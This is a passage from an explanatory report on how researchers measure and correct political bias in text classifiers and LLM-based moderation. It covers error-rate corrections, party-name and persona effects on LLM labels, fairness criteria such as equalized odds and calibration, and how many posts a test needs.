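A researcher using the word list would report almost twice as many pro-Palestinian messages as pro-Israel ones, and one using DeBERTa would report the reverse. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues trust BERTweet's even split most, partly because they had collected about the same number of messages from each side. This is weak evidence because their own analysis suggests that pro-Israel channels post more neutral, report-style messages, so equal numbers of messages don't imply equal numbers of openly partisan ones. They also balanced BERTweet's training data by removing surplus pro-Israel examples. The better reason to prefer BERTweet is that it made fewer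 errors on the labelled messages.

### Correcting an estimated share of opinion

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can correct its totals without fixing any individual label. Suppose 10% of posts express dissent, and the classifier has a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 3%. Of 1,000 posts, it finds 60 of the 100 dissenting ones and wrongly labels 27 of the other 900 as dissent, so measured dissent is 8.7% instead of 10%.

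In general, if p is the true share and m the measured one, then

m = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Solving for p gives

p = (m − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.087 − 0.03) / 0.57, which recovers the true 10%.

The uncorrected 8.7% looks close to the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this level of dissent. If dissent rose to 30%, the classifier would report 20.1%, so a rise of 20 points would look like one of 11.4. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) explains that differences between groups shrink in the same way if the classifier has the same error rates for each group. Here they shrink to 57% of their true size.

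The formula fails when error rates differ between the groups. Suppose dissent is also 10% in a second region, but people there express it more ironically and the classifier misses 60% of it. Measured dissent is then 6.7%. If the researcher uses the first region's error rates for both, the corrected shares are 10% and about 6.5%. Both regions have the same share of dissent, but the correction widens the apparent gap from 2 points to 3.5 because it divides every measured difference by 0.57.

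Yeste and Rosso found this problem when they used a classifier to measure how often news articles and party manifestos appeal to 19 values, such as security and achievement. They compared the results with expert labels for 14,569 sentences. The value "Universalism: concern" was 10.2 percentage points more common in manifestos than in news. After correction with a single pair of error rates, the gap was 30.4 points. Among sentences without this value, the classifier had wrongly found it in 8.1% of those from manifestos and 2.8% of those from news. Across all 19 values, corrections of this kind inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9.

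The obvious remedy is to measure the error rates separately in each group. This removed the inflation on average, but the rates came from so few labelled sentences that the estimates were very noisy, and the method detected none of the nine clear differences between manifestos and news. A simpler correction worked better for comparing texts from different languages:

corrected share = classifier's share + (human share − classifier's share in a labelled sample)

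The researcher needs a labelled sample from each group. If people find dissent in 10% of the second region's sample and the classifier finds it in 6.7%, the researcher adds 3.3 percentage points to the classifier's estimate for that region. With about 58 labelled documents per language, the best version of this method detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for uncorrected counts. With about six per language, it did worse than uncorrected counts. A different team labelled each language, so part of the gain may come from reproducing each team's labelling habits.

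Errors can also create a relationship that doesn't exist. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) analysed 448,000 news-site comments twice, once with human toxicity labels and once with labels from Perspective API. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but there was no detectable link between likes and toxicity in the human labels.

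TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates the pattern of a classifier's errors from a human-labelled sample and adjusts the analysis for it. In their simulations, it worked even when the errors were systematic. They also reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that had used text classifiers. Researchers reported measures such as precision or recall in 85% of these studies, but corrected their results for the classifier's errors in only one.

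## Large language models prompted to judge political speech

A researcher who prompts a large language model can start classifying posts without labelling any training examples. A fine-tuned classifier computes p(label | post), the probability of a label given the post. With a prompted classifier, the label depends on everything in the prompt:

p(label | post, instructions, source, role)

The source is anything the prompt reveals about the post's author, and the role is a character the prompt tells the model to play. Many prompts contain neither, but when a prompt includes one, changing it can change the label the model gives the same post.

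### Left-wing and right-wing stances

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether prompted models recognise left-wing and right-wing stances equally well. They gave GPT-3.5 and seven open models, including versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, about 4,100 texts from three datasets: the SemEval tweets, tweets about candidates in the 2016 US presidential election, and news articles. For example, they counted a tweet supporting Donald Trump as right-leaning and one supporting Hillary Clinton as left-leaning.

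The models did significantly better with left-leaning stances in one set of tweets and with right-leaning stances in the other. (In an early version of the paper, the text and the table of scores are inconsistent about which was which.) If the models simply favoured one side, they should have done better with that side in both datasets. Ng and colleagues conclude that the difference in performance comes mainly from the datasets.

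How the SemEval stances line up with political sides could explain part of the gap. All the right-leaning stances in that dataset are "against" something, such as feminism or legal abortion, and all the left-leaning ones are "for" something. A model that recognises support more easily than opposition would seem to favour the left, regardless of any political bias. This can't explain the gap in the election tweets, where each side has one candidate to support and one to oppose.

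Ng and colleagues tried four prompts and found no significant difference, on average, in how much the models favoured one side. But changing the prompt reversed which side Falcon 40B favoured. With one prompt, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) was 0.15 for one side's election tweets and 0.96 for the other's. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scores were 0.82 and 0.53. Asking the models to consider a text's political bias before labelling its stance did not remove the gap between the sides.

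These models are long out of date, and some of their mistakes were basic. In one example, three of the five models labelled a prayer for patience as a tweet in favour of atheism. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that sentiment and contested targets, such as abortion, Trump and Clinton, also skewed models' stance labels. A model prompted for stance may therefore still confuse it with sentiment.

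### The same statement under different party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment in which human coders labelled immigration statements with randomly assigned party names. They gave the same 200 statements to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration, both without a party name and with each of four party names. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The researchers ran each version ten times and used the majority label.

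The table shows how three of the names changed the probability of each label, in percentage points, compared with no name:

| Party named | "Positive" | "Neutral" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

Naming the centre-right People's Party made the labels slightly more negative, but the effect was significant only when the analysis controlled for each statement's content.

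The human coders had responded only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, the two parties furthest from the centre. Vallejo Vera and Driggers' new analysis of the coders' data also removes the oddity in the original study's abstract, because the coefficients they report show that the Freedom Party's name made coders more likely, not less, to choose "negative".

The models also responded more strongly to party names than people did. The study's preprint, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, compares the two with the same statistical method and reports that the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 22 points for human coders and 45.6 points for the models. The 45.6 is much larger than the 13.9 in the table because it describes a statement of average tone, while the table averages over all statements, including clear-cut ones whose labels no party name would change. Noise may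 explain part of the difference between models and humans, since each model's label is the majority of ten runs and each coder read a statement only once.

Party names mattered most when the text contained few clues. GPT-4o changed its label from neutral to positive for 18% of statements when they carried the Social Democrats' name, and never from neutral to negative. Human coders changed their labels to positive and to negative about equally often.

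Vallejo Vera and Driggers found shifts of similar size when they told the models to ignore the party, and the shift towards "positive" for the Greens and Social Democrats was slightly larger. But party names made no systematic difference in 200 other statements from Austrian debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects. The effect seems to depend on the model having learned what each party usually says about the topic.

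It is sometimes reasonable for a model to use the party's name when judging a statement. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be kind or threatening depending on the speaker. But using the name can distort a study of whether the Freedom Party has softened its position. If the model labels ambiguous statements negative because of the party's name, the labels will partly reproduce the party's reputation, and the researcher will underestimate any softening.

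### Authors who depart from their country's expected view

A prompt can include an author's nationality as well as their party. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics. The same models then rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 100%. Each model rated every statement ten times, with different author information each time: no author, "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed AI model, or one of the four models by name.

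Agreement fell when the supposed author was from China. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek's agreement was 24.4 points lower than when no author was given, Grok 2's was 14.2 points lower and o3-mini's was 2.6 points lower. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not significant. The effect was smaller across all topics, where DeepSeek had the largest drop, 6.2 points, even though a Chinese company developed it.

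Germani and Spitale argue that the models judge a text by the view expected from someone of the author's nationality. The models' explanations suggest this rather than general hostility to Chinese people. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which a Chinese author would be expected to support. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal, publicly funded healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was American, and its explanation was that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

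If so, the effect hurts dissenters most. A Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence would get a lower rating than an unidentified person who wrote the same words. Platforms could reproduce this effect by including the account's country in a moderation prompt, as the Meta team's template allows. It is uncertain whether the effect would carry over to moderation, because Germani and Spitale measured agreement with a statement, not whether it broke a rule. A model can give a post a low agreement rating and still label it acceptable.

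The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, emphasises that the models agreed with the statements more than 90% on average when they had no information about the author. It quotes Spitale as saying, "There is no LLM war of ideologies." This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the four models had written all the statements, so the test probably contained few positions that any of them would reject. Even so, with no author given, DeepSeek agreed 92% with its own statements on Taiwan and 56% with Grok 2's.

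The University of Zurich recommends running each evaluation twice, with and without the source. Removing the source can make the labels less accurate. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) cites an experiment on a political forum in which information about the user improved the accuracy of stance labels by 17.5% to 38.5%. The prompts summarised each user's earlier posts, including their ideological leaning. Such a summary helps when people repeat their usual position but could mislead the model when they disagree with their own side.

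### Assigning the model a political role

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a model a political role changes what it flags. They started with 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had six open models take the political compass test as each person. For each model, they then chose 400 personas from the extremes of the compass and had the model classify posts while playing each one. The test's weaknesses matter less here because the researchers used it only to select extreme personas.

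The first test used a sample of 10,000 texts from the larger hate speech dataset that Feng and colleagues had used. Llama 3.1 70B was 78.0% accurate without a persona and 78.3% accurate on average with one. But it flagged 36.7% of the texts with left-libertarian personas and 31.5% with right-authoritarian ones. With the left-libertarian personas, it caught more of the hateful texts (83.5% against 73.8%), but a slightly smaller share of the texts it flagged were hateful. The difference resembles a change in the threshold for flagging a text, and a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed it.

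The effect was larger and took a different form when the texts attacked political groups. For this test, the researchers used 688 Reddit posts, all of which human annotators had labelled as hateful. Each cell shows the percentage that the model flagged with left-wing personas first and right-wing personas second:

| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
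| Democrats | 54.8 / 41.5 | 49.8 / 44.4 | 64.9 / 49.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 63.1 / 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 / 40.6 | 45.1 / 51.4 | 55.5 / 68.0 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |

With left-wing personas, the smallest model flagged more attacks regardless of their target, as if its threshold for flagging were lower. The two larger models flagged more attacks on the persona's own side, whether left or right. Civelli and colleagues call this defensive bias. A single change of threshold can't produce it, because that would move the flagging rates for all targets in the same direction.

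Civelli and colleagues conclude that the bias seems to grow with model size. Their evidence is limited, since they compare only three models, one of them from a different family. The two Llama models do fit the conclusion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, personas from the same part of the political compass agreed with each other at 0.65 for the 8B model, and personas from different parts at 0.56. For the 70B model, the figures were 0.58 and 0.41, so the gap was about twice as wide.

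The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), a press release from April, describes the same study. It lists the same researchers, six models, 200,000 personas and 400 extreme personas, and adds that a journal has published the work. It quotes Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, as saying that models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. However, the political posts in the test were all hateful abuse, so the test measures how often each persona missed abuse but not how often it would wrongly flag legitimate criticism.

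Debevc and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 with eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The models' average probability of "hate" varied across personas with a standard deviation of at most 0.13, which fits the small effect that Civelli and colleagues found on general hate speech. The texts concerned groups such as women and Muslims, not political camps, so the defensive pattern could be just as strong in these newer models.

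Political personas reduced accuracy more when the models labelled sentiment. Debevc and colleagues asked the models whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative sentiment towards their targets. On average, ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist persona lowered it by about 3. These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 topics.

### What a role leaves unknown about the default

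Assigning a persona to a model shows what it can be made to do, but not how it behaves by default. In the test with political abuse, Civelli and colleagues report results for left-wing and right-wing personas but not for the models without one, so Llama 70B without a persona could resemble either one or fall between them.

A centrist persona can't serve as a neutral baseline either. Debevc and colleagues found that, with no persona, the larger models leaned left and libertarian on the political compass, and that telling them to be centrist mostly made their answers milder. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of strong answers to the economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of answers on the left fell only from 71% to 64%.

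Some roles also don't work as intended. When the prompt described an authoritarian left-winger, most models moved left on economic statements. But only 48% of answers to social statements were on the authoritarian side, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. This figure excludes the smallest model, whose answers were close to random. Using this persona to study how authoritarian left-wingers would moderate posts would give misleading results.

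Models' default leanings are hard to measure with questionnaires, although Faulborn and colleagues generally found instruction-tuned models further to the left. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) instead uses real posts by politicians from ruling and opposition parties in different countries, which are closer to what moderators deal with. Neither larger size nor instruction tuning consistently made the models' stances more stable. However, a model's stance towards a post is not the same as its decision about whether the post breaks a rule.

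### When moderation systems disagree

Another approach is to give several systems the same texts and compare their decisions. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective, and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

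Their 1.3 million test sentences came from a template. Most combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and some also called for exclusion or violence. A small share were neutral or positive. The groups included races, religions, occupations and ideologies, and the researchers used both neutral terms and slurs to name them.

The systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender and sexual orientation than about attacks based on education, class or personal interests. Their decisions on statements about Christians also varied widely. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech. Some disagreements arose because the systems treated slurs differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service flagged sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive message.

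The Annenberg School for Communication quotes Lelkes as saying that the inconsistencies leave some communities "far more vulnerable to online hate than others". That would be true if a platform's system missed more attacks on those communities than on others, but disagreement between systems doesn't show that it does. Suppose one system flags 60 of 100 posts about Christians and another flags 30 of them. If 30 of the posts break the rules, the first system has wrongly flagged at least 30. If 60 do, the second has missed at least 30. To know how many posts break the rules, someone has to decide what the rules forbid. For example, "All [slur] are great people" breaks a rule against all slurs but not a rule against hostility.

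Showing bias against Christians would require evidence that the same system treats comparable posts about different religious groups differently. A system that flags 60% of comparable posts about every religion is strict but treats the religions alike, so even an error of this kind would not prove bias.

Systems can agree with each other and still be biased. In the Austrian experiment, the Freedom Party's name moved all four models towards "negative". A researcher who compared the models' labels only with each other could have mistaken this shared error for accuracy.

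## Comparing error rates between groups and viewpoints

Testing a classifier for viewpoint bias requires comparing its error rates on each side's posts. The result depends on which posts the tester samples, who labels them, and which definition of equal treatment the tester chooses.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester first needs to know what decision the classifier feeds into and whom its errors harm. If a platform removes flagged posts, a false positive silences the writer and a false negative leaves an attack online, so each rate should be compared between groups separately. In other tasks, both kinds of error do similar harm. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, label which groups a post is about, and argue that mistaking a post about Latino people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. They therefore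 aim for equal accuracy, and prove that this conflicts with equal error rates when some groups are targets more often than others. The same conflict arises in moderation when one group breaks the rules more often. If 5% of one group's posts and 20% of another's break the rules, a classifier that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable posts in both groups is 97.1% accurate for the first group and 94.4% accurate for the second.

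The next step is to define the viewpoint groups before looking at any scores. If the complaint is about a new policing law, "for and against the law" is a better grouping than "left and right". Using a language model to sort the posts can introduce the model's errors into the groups. Sorting authors by the politicians they follow avoids this, but misplaces people who disagree with their side.

The sample must include posts that the classifier did not flag, because those are the posts that contain the violations it missed. Flags are rare, so sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately saves work, but the tester then has to scale each sample back up. Suppose a classifier flags 400 of one side's 10,000 posts, and raters read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged posts. They find 60 acceptable posts among the flagged ones and 2 violations among the unflagged ones. Scaled up, that makes 120 wrongful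 flags and 96 missed violations, for a false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 26%. Pooling the 400 sampled posts without scaling would give 23% and 1.4%. The false negative rate of 26% is imprecise, because one more violation among the sampled unflagged posts would raise it to 34%.

Annotators' politics can affect their labels, so annotators from more than one political side should label the posts, without seeing the classifier's decisions. The tester then computes each group's error rates, with a margin of error, at several thresholds. Platforms change their thresholds, and a gap at 0.8 could disappear or reverse at 0.6.

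### How many posts a test needs

Small tests can miss large gaps in error rates. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 4 of 200 acceptable posts from one side and 8 of 200 from the other. The rates are 2% and 4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 5.3 percentage points, so the classifier might even be harsher on the first side.

To tell two rates r₁ and r₂ apart, a tester needs about this many posts in each group:

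n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For error rates of 2% and 4%, the variances p(1 − p) sum to 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058, and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 1,140.

| Rates to tell apart | Posts needed in each group |
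|---|---|
| False positive rates of 2% and 4% | 1,140 acceptable posts |
| False positive rates of 2% and 3% | 3,820 acceptable posts |
| False negative rates of 20% and 30% | 290 violating posts |

If 5% of posts break the rules, a random sample needs about 5,800 posts from each side to contain the 290 violations in the last row. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, so the test needs more posts if a few accounts wrote most of them.

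Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" gap is 64%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops methods that limit the share of false alarms among the groups a test flags. It applies them to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and checks every combination of race, sex and age group. The known excess of false positives among Black defendants was concentrated among the younger ones. A test of political posts could similarly find that a gap between two parties comes mostly from one faction.

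### Three definitions of equal treatment

Much of the theory of fair classification comes from the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. They were using different definitions of fairness:

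| Criterion | What must be the same for both groups |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of flags that are right |
| Calibration | The share of violations among posts with any given score |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires a classifier's decision to be independent of the group given the true label. *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software library for fairness tests, calls this "separation" and uses "sufficiency" for the family of criteria that includes calibration.

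This definition of calibration doesn't require scores to equal probabilities. Perspective's scores don't, but they would still meet the definition if a given score, such as 0.8, meant the same chance of toxicity for both sides' comments.

People who write acceptable posts care about the false positive rate, while moderators who read the flagged posts care about precision, because it determines how much to trust a flag.

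### Why the definitions conflict

When violations are more common on one side, a classifier generally can't satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this with a short formula. Let p be the share of posts that break the rules, TPR the share of violations that the classifier catches, and PPV its precision. The violations it catches make up p × TPR of all posts. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of all posts, and dividing by the share of acceptable posts, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

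FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of violations on both sides of a debate, and 70% of its flags are right on both sides. For every 1,000 posts:

| | Side with 5% violations | Side with 10% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 40 | 80 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 17 | 34 |
| All acceptable posts | 950 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 3.8% |

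An acceptable post from the second side is twice as likely to be flagged as one from the first. Lowering the second side's false positive rate to 1.8% while still catching 80% of its violations would raise its precision to 83%, so flags would no longer be equally likely to be correct on both sides.

The formula explains how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision required unequal error rates. Chouldechova also found this imbalance across the whole range of cut-offs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If scores are accurate probabilities in both groups, the groups can't have the same average score for violating posts and also the same average score for acceptable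 posts, unless they have equal rates of violation or the classifier predicts perfectly. Meeting these conditions even approximately requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect prediction.

An example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the size of the effect for a calibrated score. Half of group A and 30% of group B are actually positive. With a threshold of 0.50 for both groups, precision is similar (73.1% for A and 68.5% for B), but the false positive rate is 26.7% for A and 9.3% for B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and nearly equalizes the false negative rates, but reduces B's precision to about 54%.

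The false positive rate is the most relevant of these measures to complaints that a platform silences one side, because it measures how often the classifier flags posts that follow the rules. But *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that a group's false positive rate depends on how risky its members are as well as how the classifier treats them. If a classifier wrongly flags 40 of a group's 1,000 acceptable political posts, the rate is 4%. If the same people also write 1,000 acceptable posts about football and the classifier flags none of them, the rate falls to 2%, even though the classifier treats their political posts the same way. A tester should therefore compare posts on the same topic. Even then, a side that writes more posts that are harsh but just within the rules will have more false positives.

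Error rates also can't show what caused a gap. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests using only the decisions or scores, the true labels and the groups can't distinguish some situations that people would judge differently. A classifier that reacts to the name of a minority could produce the same error table as one that reacts to an opinion about that minority.

### Comparing scores without choosing a threshold

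Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, propose measures that don't depend on a threshold. Three of them use AUC, the probability that a random violating post gets a higher score than a random acceptable one. They differ in where the posts come from:

| Measure | Violating posts from | Acceptable posts from | A low value suggests |
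|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Everyone else | The group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | The group | Everyone else | Missed violations in the group |

The abbreviations stand for "background positive, subgroup negative" and the reverse, where "positive" means violating.

Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw applied the measures to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, using template sentences. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the Subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model was very good at telling toxic sentences with the word from harmless ones. The BPSN AUC was only 0.43, which means that harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences without it more than half the time. No single threshold could have worked for both. In a later version, the BPSN AUC was 0.91. Both versions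 showed more bias on a set of real comments than on the templates.

These tests compared groups mentioned in comments. To test for viewpoint bias, a tester could instead treat posts against a law as the group and posts in favour as the background.

The three AUC measures can miss a shift in one group's scores. If a model gives that group's posts higher scores, but not high enough for its acceptable posts to outscore other people's violating ones, all three measures stay near 1. A single threshold could then work well for everyone, but the platform may be using a different one that wrongly flags acceptable posts from that group alone. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. For acceptable posts, this is the probability that a random post from the group scores higher than a random post from outside it, minus one half. A gap of zero means no overall shift.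 In one simulated example, every AUC was at least 0.99 while the gap was 0.42, close to its maximum of 0.5.

### When one side gets flagged more

A difference in how many posts or accounts a platform sanctions does not by itself prove bias, though people often treat it as proof. Even with equal error rates, a classifier will flag more posts from a group that breaks the rules more often. If it catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable posts on both sides, it will flag 5.9% of posts from a side with 5% violations and 9.8% from a side with 10%. Making the flag rates equal by flagging more of the first side's acceptable posts would raise that side's false positive rate from 2% to 6.1%. Hardt and colleagues also object to requiring equal rates of decisions, because this would rule out even a perfect classifier when the groups' true rates differ, and would allow careful decisions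 for one group and careless ones for the other.

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues applied this reasoning to Twitter in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), a press release about the paper, they sampled 9,000 users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers conclude that a neutral policy against misinformation would also have led to more suspensions of conservatives.

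This undermines the argument that unequal suspensions show bias, but it doesn't prove that Twitter was neutral. The similarity of the two ratios, 4.4 and about 4, is weak evidence of neutrality because sharing a link to an unreliable site is not itself a violation, and Twitter could suspend accounts for other reasons. The press release says at one point that people should not attribute the asymmetry to partisan bias, but later says, correctly, that the analysis doesn't rule out bias. To test for bias directly, researchers would need to compare how often Twitter suspended rule-abiding users on each side.

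Toxicity scores raise the same question. In April 2026, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, analysed 726,566 posts on X from the five weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. They used a Llama model to sort the posts by ideology and OpenAI's moderation model to detect toxicity. The table shows the percentage of posts that the moderation model flagged:

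| Topic | Left-leaning posts | Right-leaning posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 18.9 | 21.4 |
| Immigration | 18.5 | 36.8 |
| Violent crime | 47.8 | 65.8 |
| Abortion | 17.5 | 34.0 |
| Foreign policy | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| Economy | 9.4 | 8.8 |

These are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody checked the posts for toxicity by hand. Right-leaning users may have written more abuse about immigration. Cao and colleagues also warn that the moderation model may not reliably distinguish hostility from descriptions of violence, so some of the 18-point gap could be false positives if right-leaning posts on immigration describe crimes more often. X may also have removed some of the most toxic posts before the researchers could collect them.

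The choice of classifier and posts also matters. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, used Perspective on original posts and replies from the same election dataset, over a longer period. Republican posts scored very slightly higher for toxicity, with a random Republican post outscoring a random Democratic one about 50.7% of the time. The difference was statistically significant because the sample contained more than 260,000 posts. In replies to the other party's posts, Democrats had the higher median score, 0.263 against 0.237 for Republicans. Which party appears more toxic therefore depends on whether a tester samples original posts or replies across party lines.

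### Checking for slanted labels

A reasonable objection to Mosleh and colleagues' argument is that the labels for unreliable news and toxicity may themselves be politically biased. If the people who decide which news sites are unreliable lean left, conservatives will seem to share more bad information whatever they share. Conservatives will also seem more toxic if the model learned from people who find right-wing anger more offensive than left-wing anger. Comparing enforcement with such labels would only show that two biased measures agree.

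Researchers can test for political slant among raters by using raters from both parties. According to MIT Sloan, Mosleh and colleagues had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, then repeated the comparison using ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Both sets of ratings gave roughly the same fourfold difference, so a left-wing slant among the fact-checkers is unlikely to explain it.

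Averaging ratings from equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans cancels their biases only if the biases are equally strong. If Democrats rate a conservative site one point too low and Republicans rate it one point too high, the average is right. If Republicans rate it only 0.6 points too high, the average is still 0.2 points too low.

Balanced groups can also judge individual articles fairly well. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate articles from a set of 207 that Facebook had selected for possible fact-checking. Three professionals researched all 207. The professionals' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. When raters could see the publisher, the average of 22 politically balanced ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the professionals' average. Democrats agreed with the professionals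 more than Republicans did, but the data can't show whether Democrats judged the articles better or the professionals shared their slant.

X's Community Notes goes further than averaging. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it highly. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 proposed notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that received proposed notes, and 70% of those whose notes counted as helpful. If hostile Democrats had caused the imbalance, requiring agreement should have reduced it. Republicans also didn't seem to outnumber Democrats on X. This is strong evidence of a real difference in misleading posts, although it depends on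 which posts people chose to write notes about. A false claim that one party firmly believes may also never get a helpful note.

Balancing raters between two parties doesn't protect every group. Allen and colleagues point out that Democrats and Republicans are roughly equal in number, but that elsewhere a majority could use such ratings to rate falsehoods about a marginalized group as true. A panel with equal numbers from both parties could also share a prejudice against a movement that both parties oppose.

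Judgements about what to remove are also harder to balance, because the parties disagree about the rules as well as the facts. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed false headlines to 1,120 Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted to remove the headlines 69% of the time and Republicans 34%. The gap remained among people who agreed that the headlines were inaccurate. Republicans were equally willing to remove false headlines that helped either party, while Democrats were 11 percentage points less willing to remove those that helped their own.

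Democrats and Republicans disagree mostly about how much hate speech to remove. In an experiment with 3,357 Americans, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found that both parties prioritized removing attacks on Black and Jewish people over attacks on white people, and more severe attacks over milder ones. But Democrats were generally 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove a given kind of post. Only Democrats, however, prioritized removing attacks on Palestinians over attacks on white people.

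A majority vote of a panel with raters from both parties would hide how the parties' labels differ. Researchers learn more by asking raters separate questions about whether a claim is false, whether a post attacks someone and whether the platform should remove it, and then calculating the classifier's error rates against each party's labels. If right-leaning posts have the higher false positive rate under both parties' labels, partisan labelling is unlikely to explain the gap. If each party's labels show more false positives among posts from its own side, the parties disagree about which posts are acceptable, and collecting more labels won't resolve that.

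## Tests that change one element of a text

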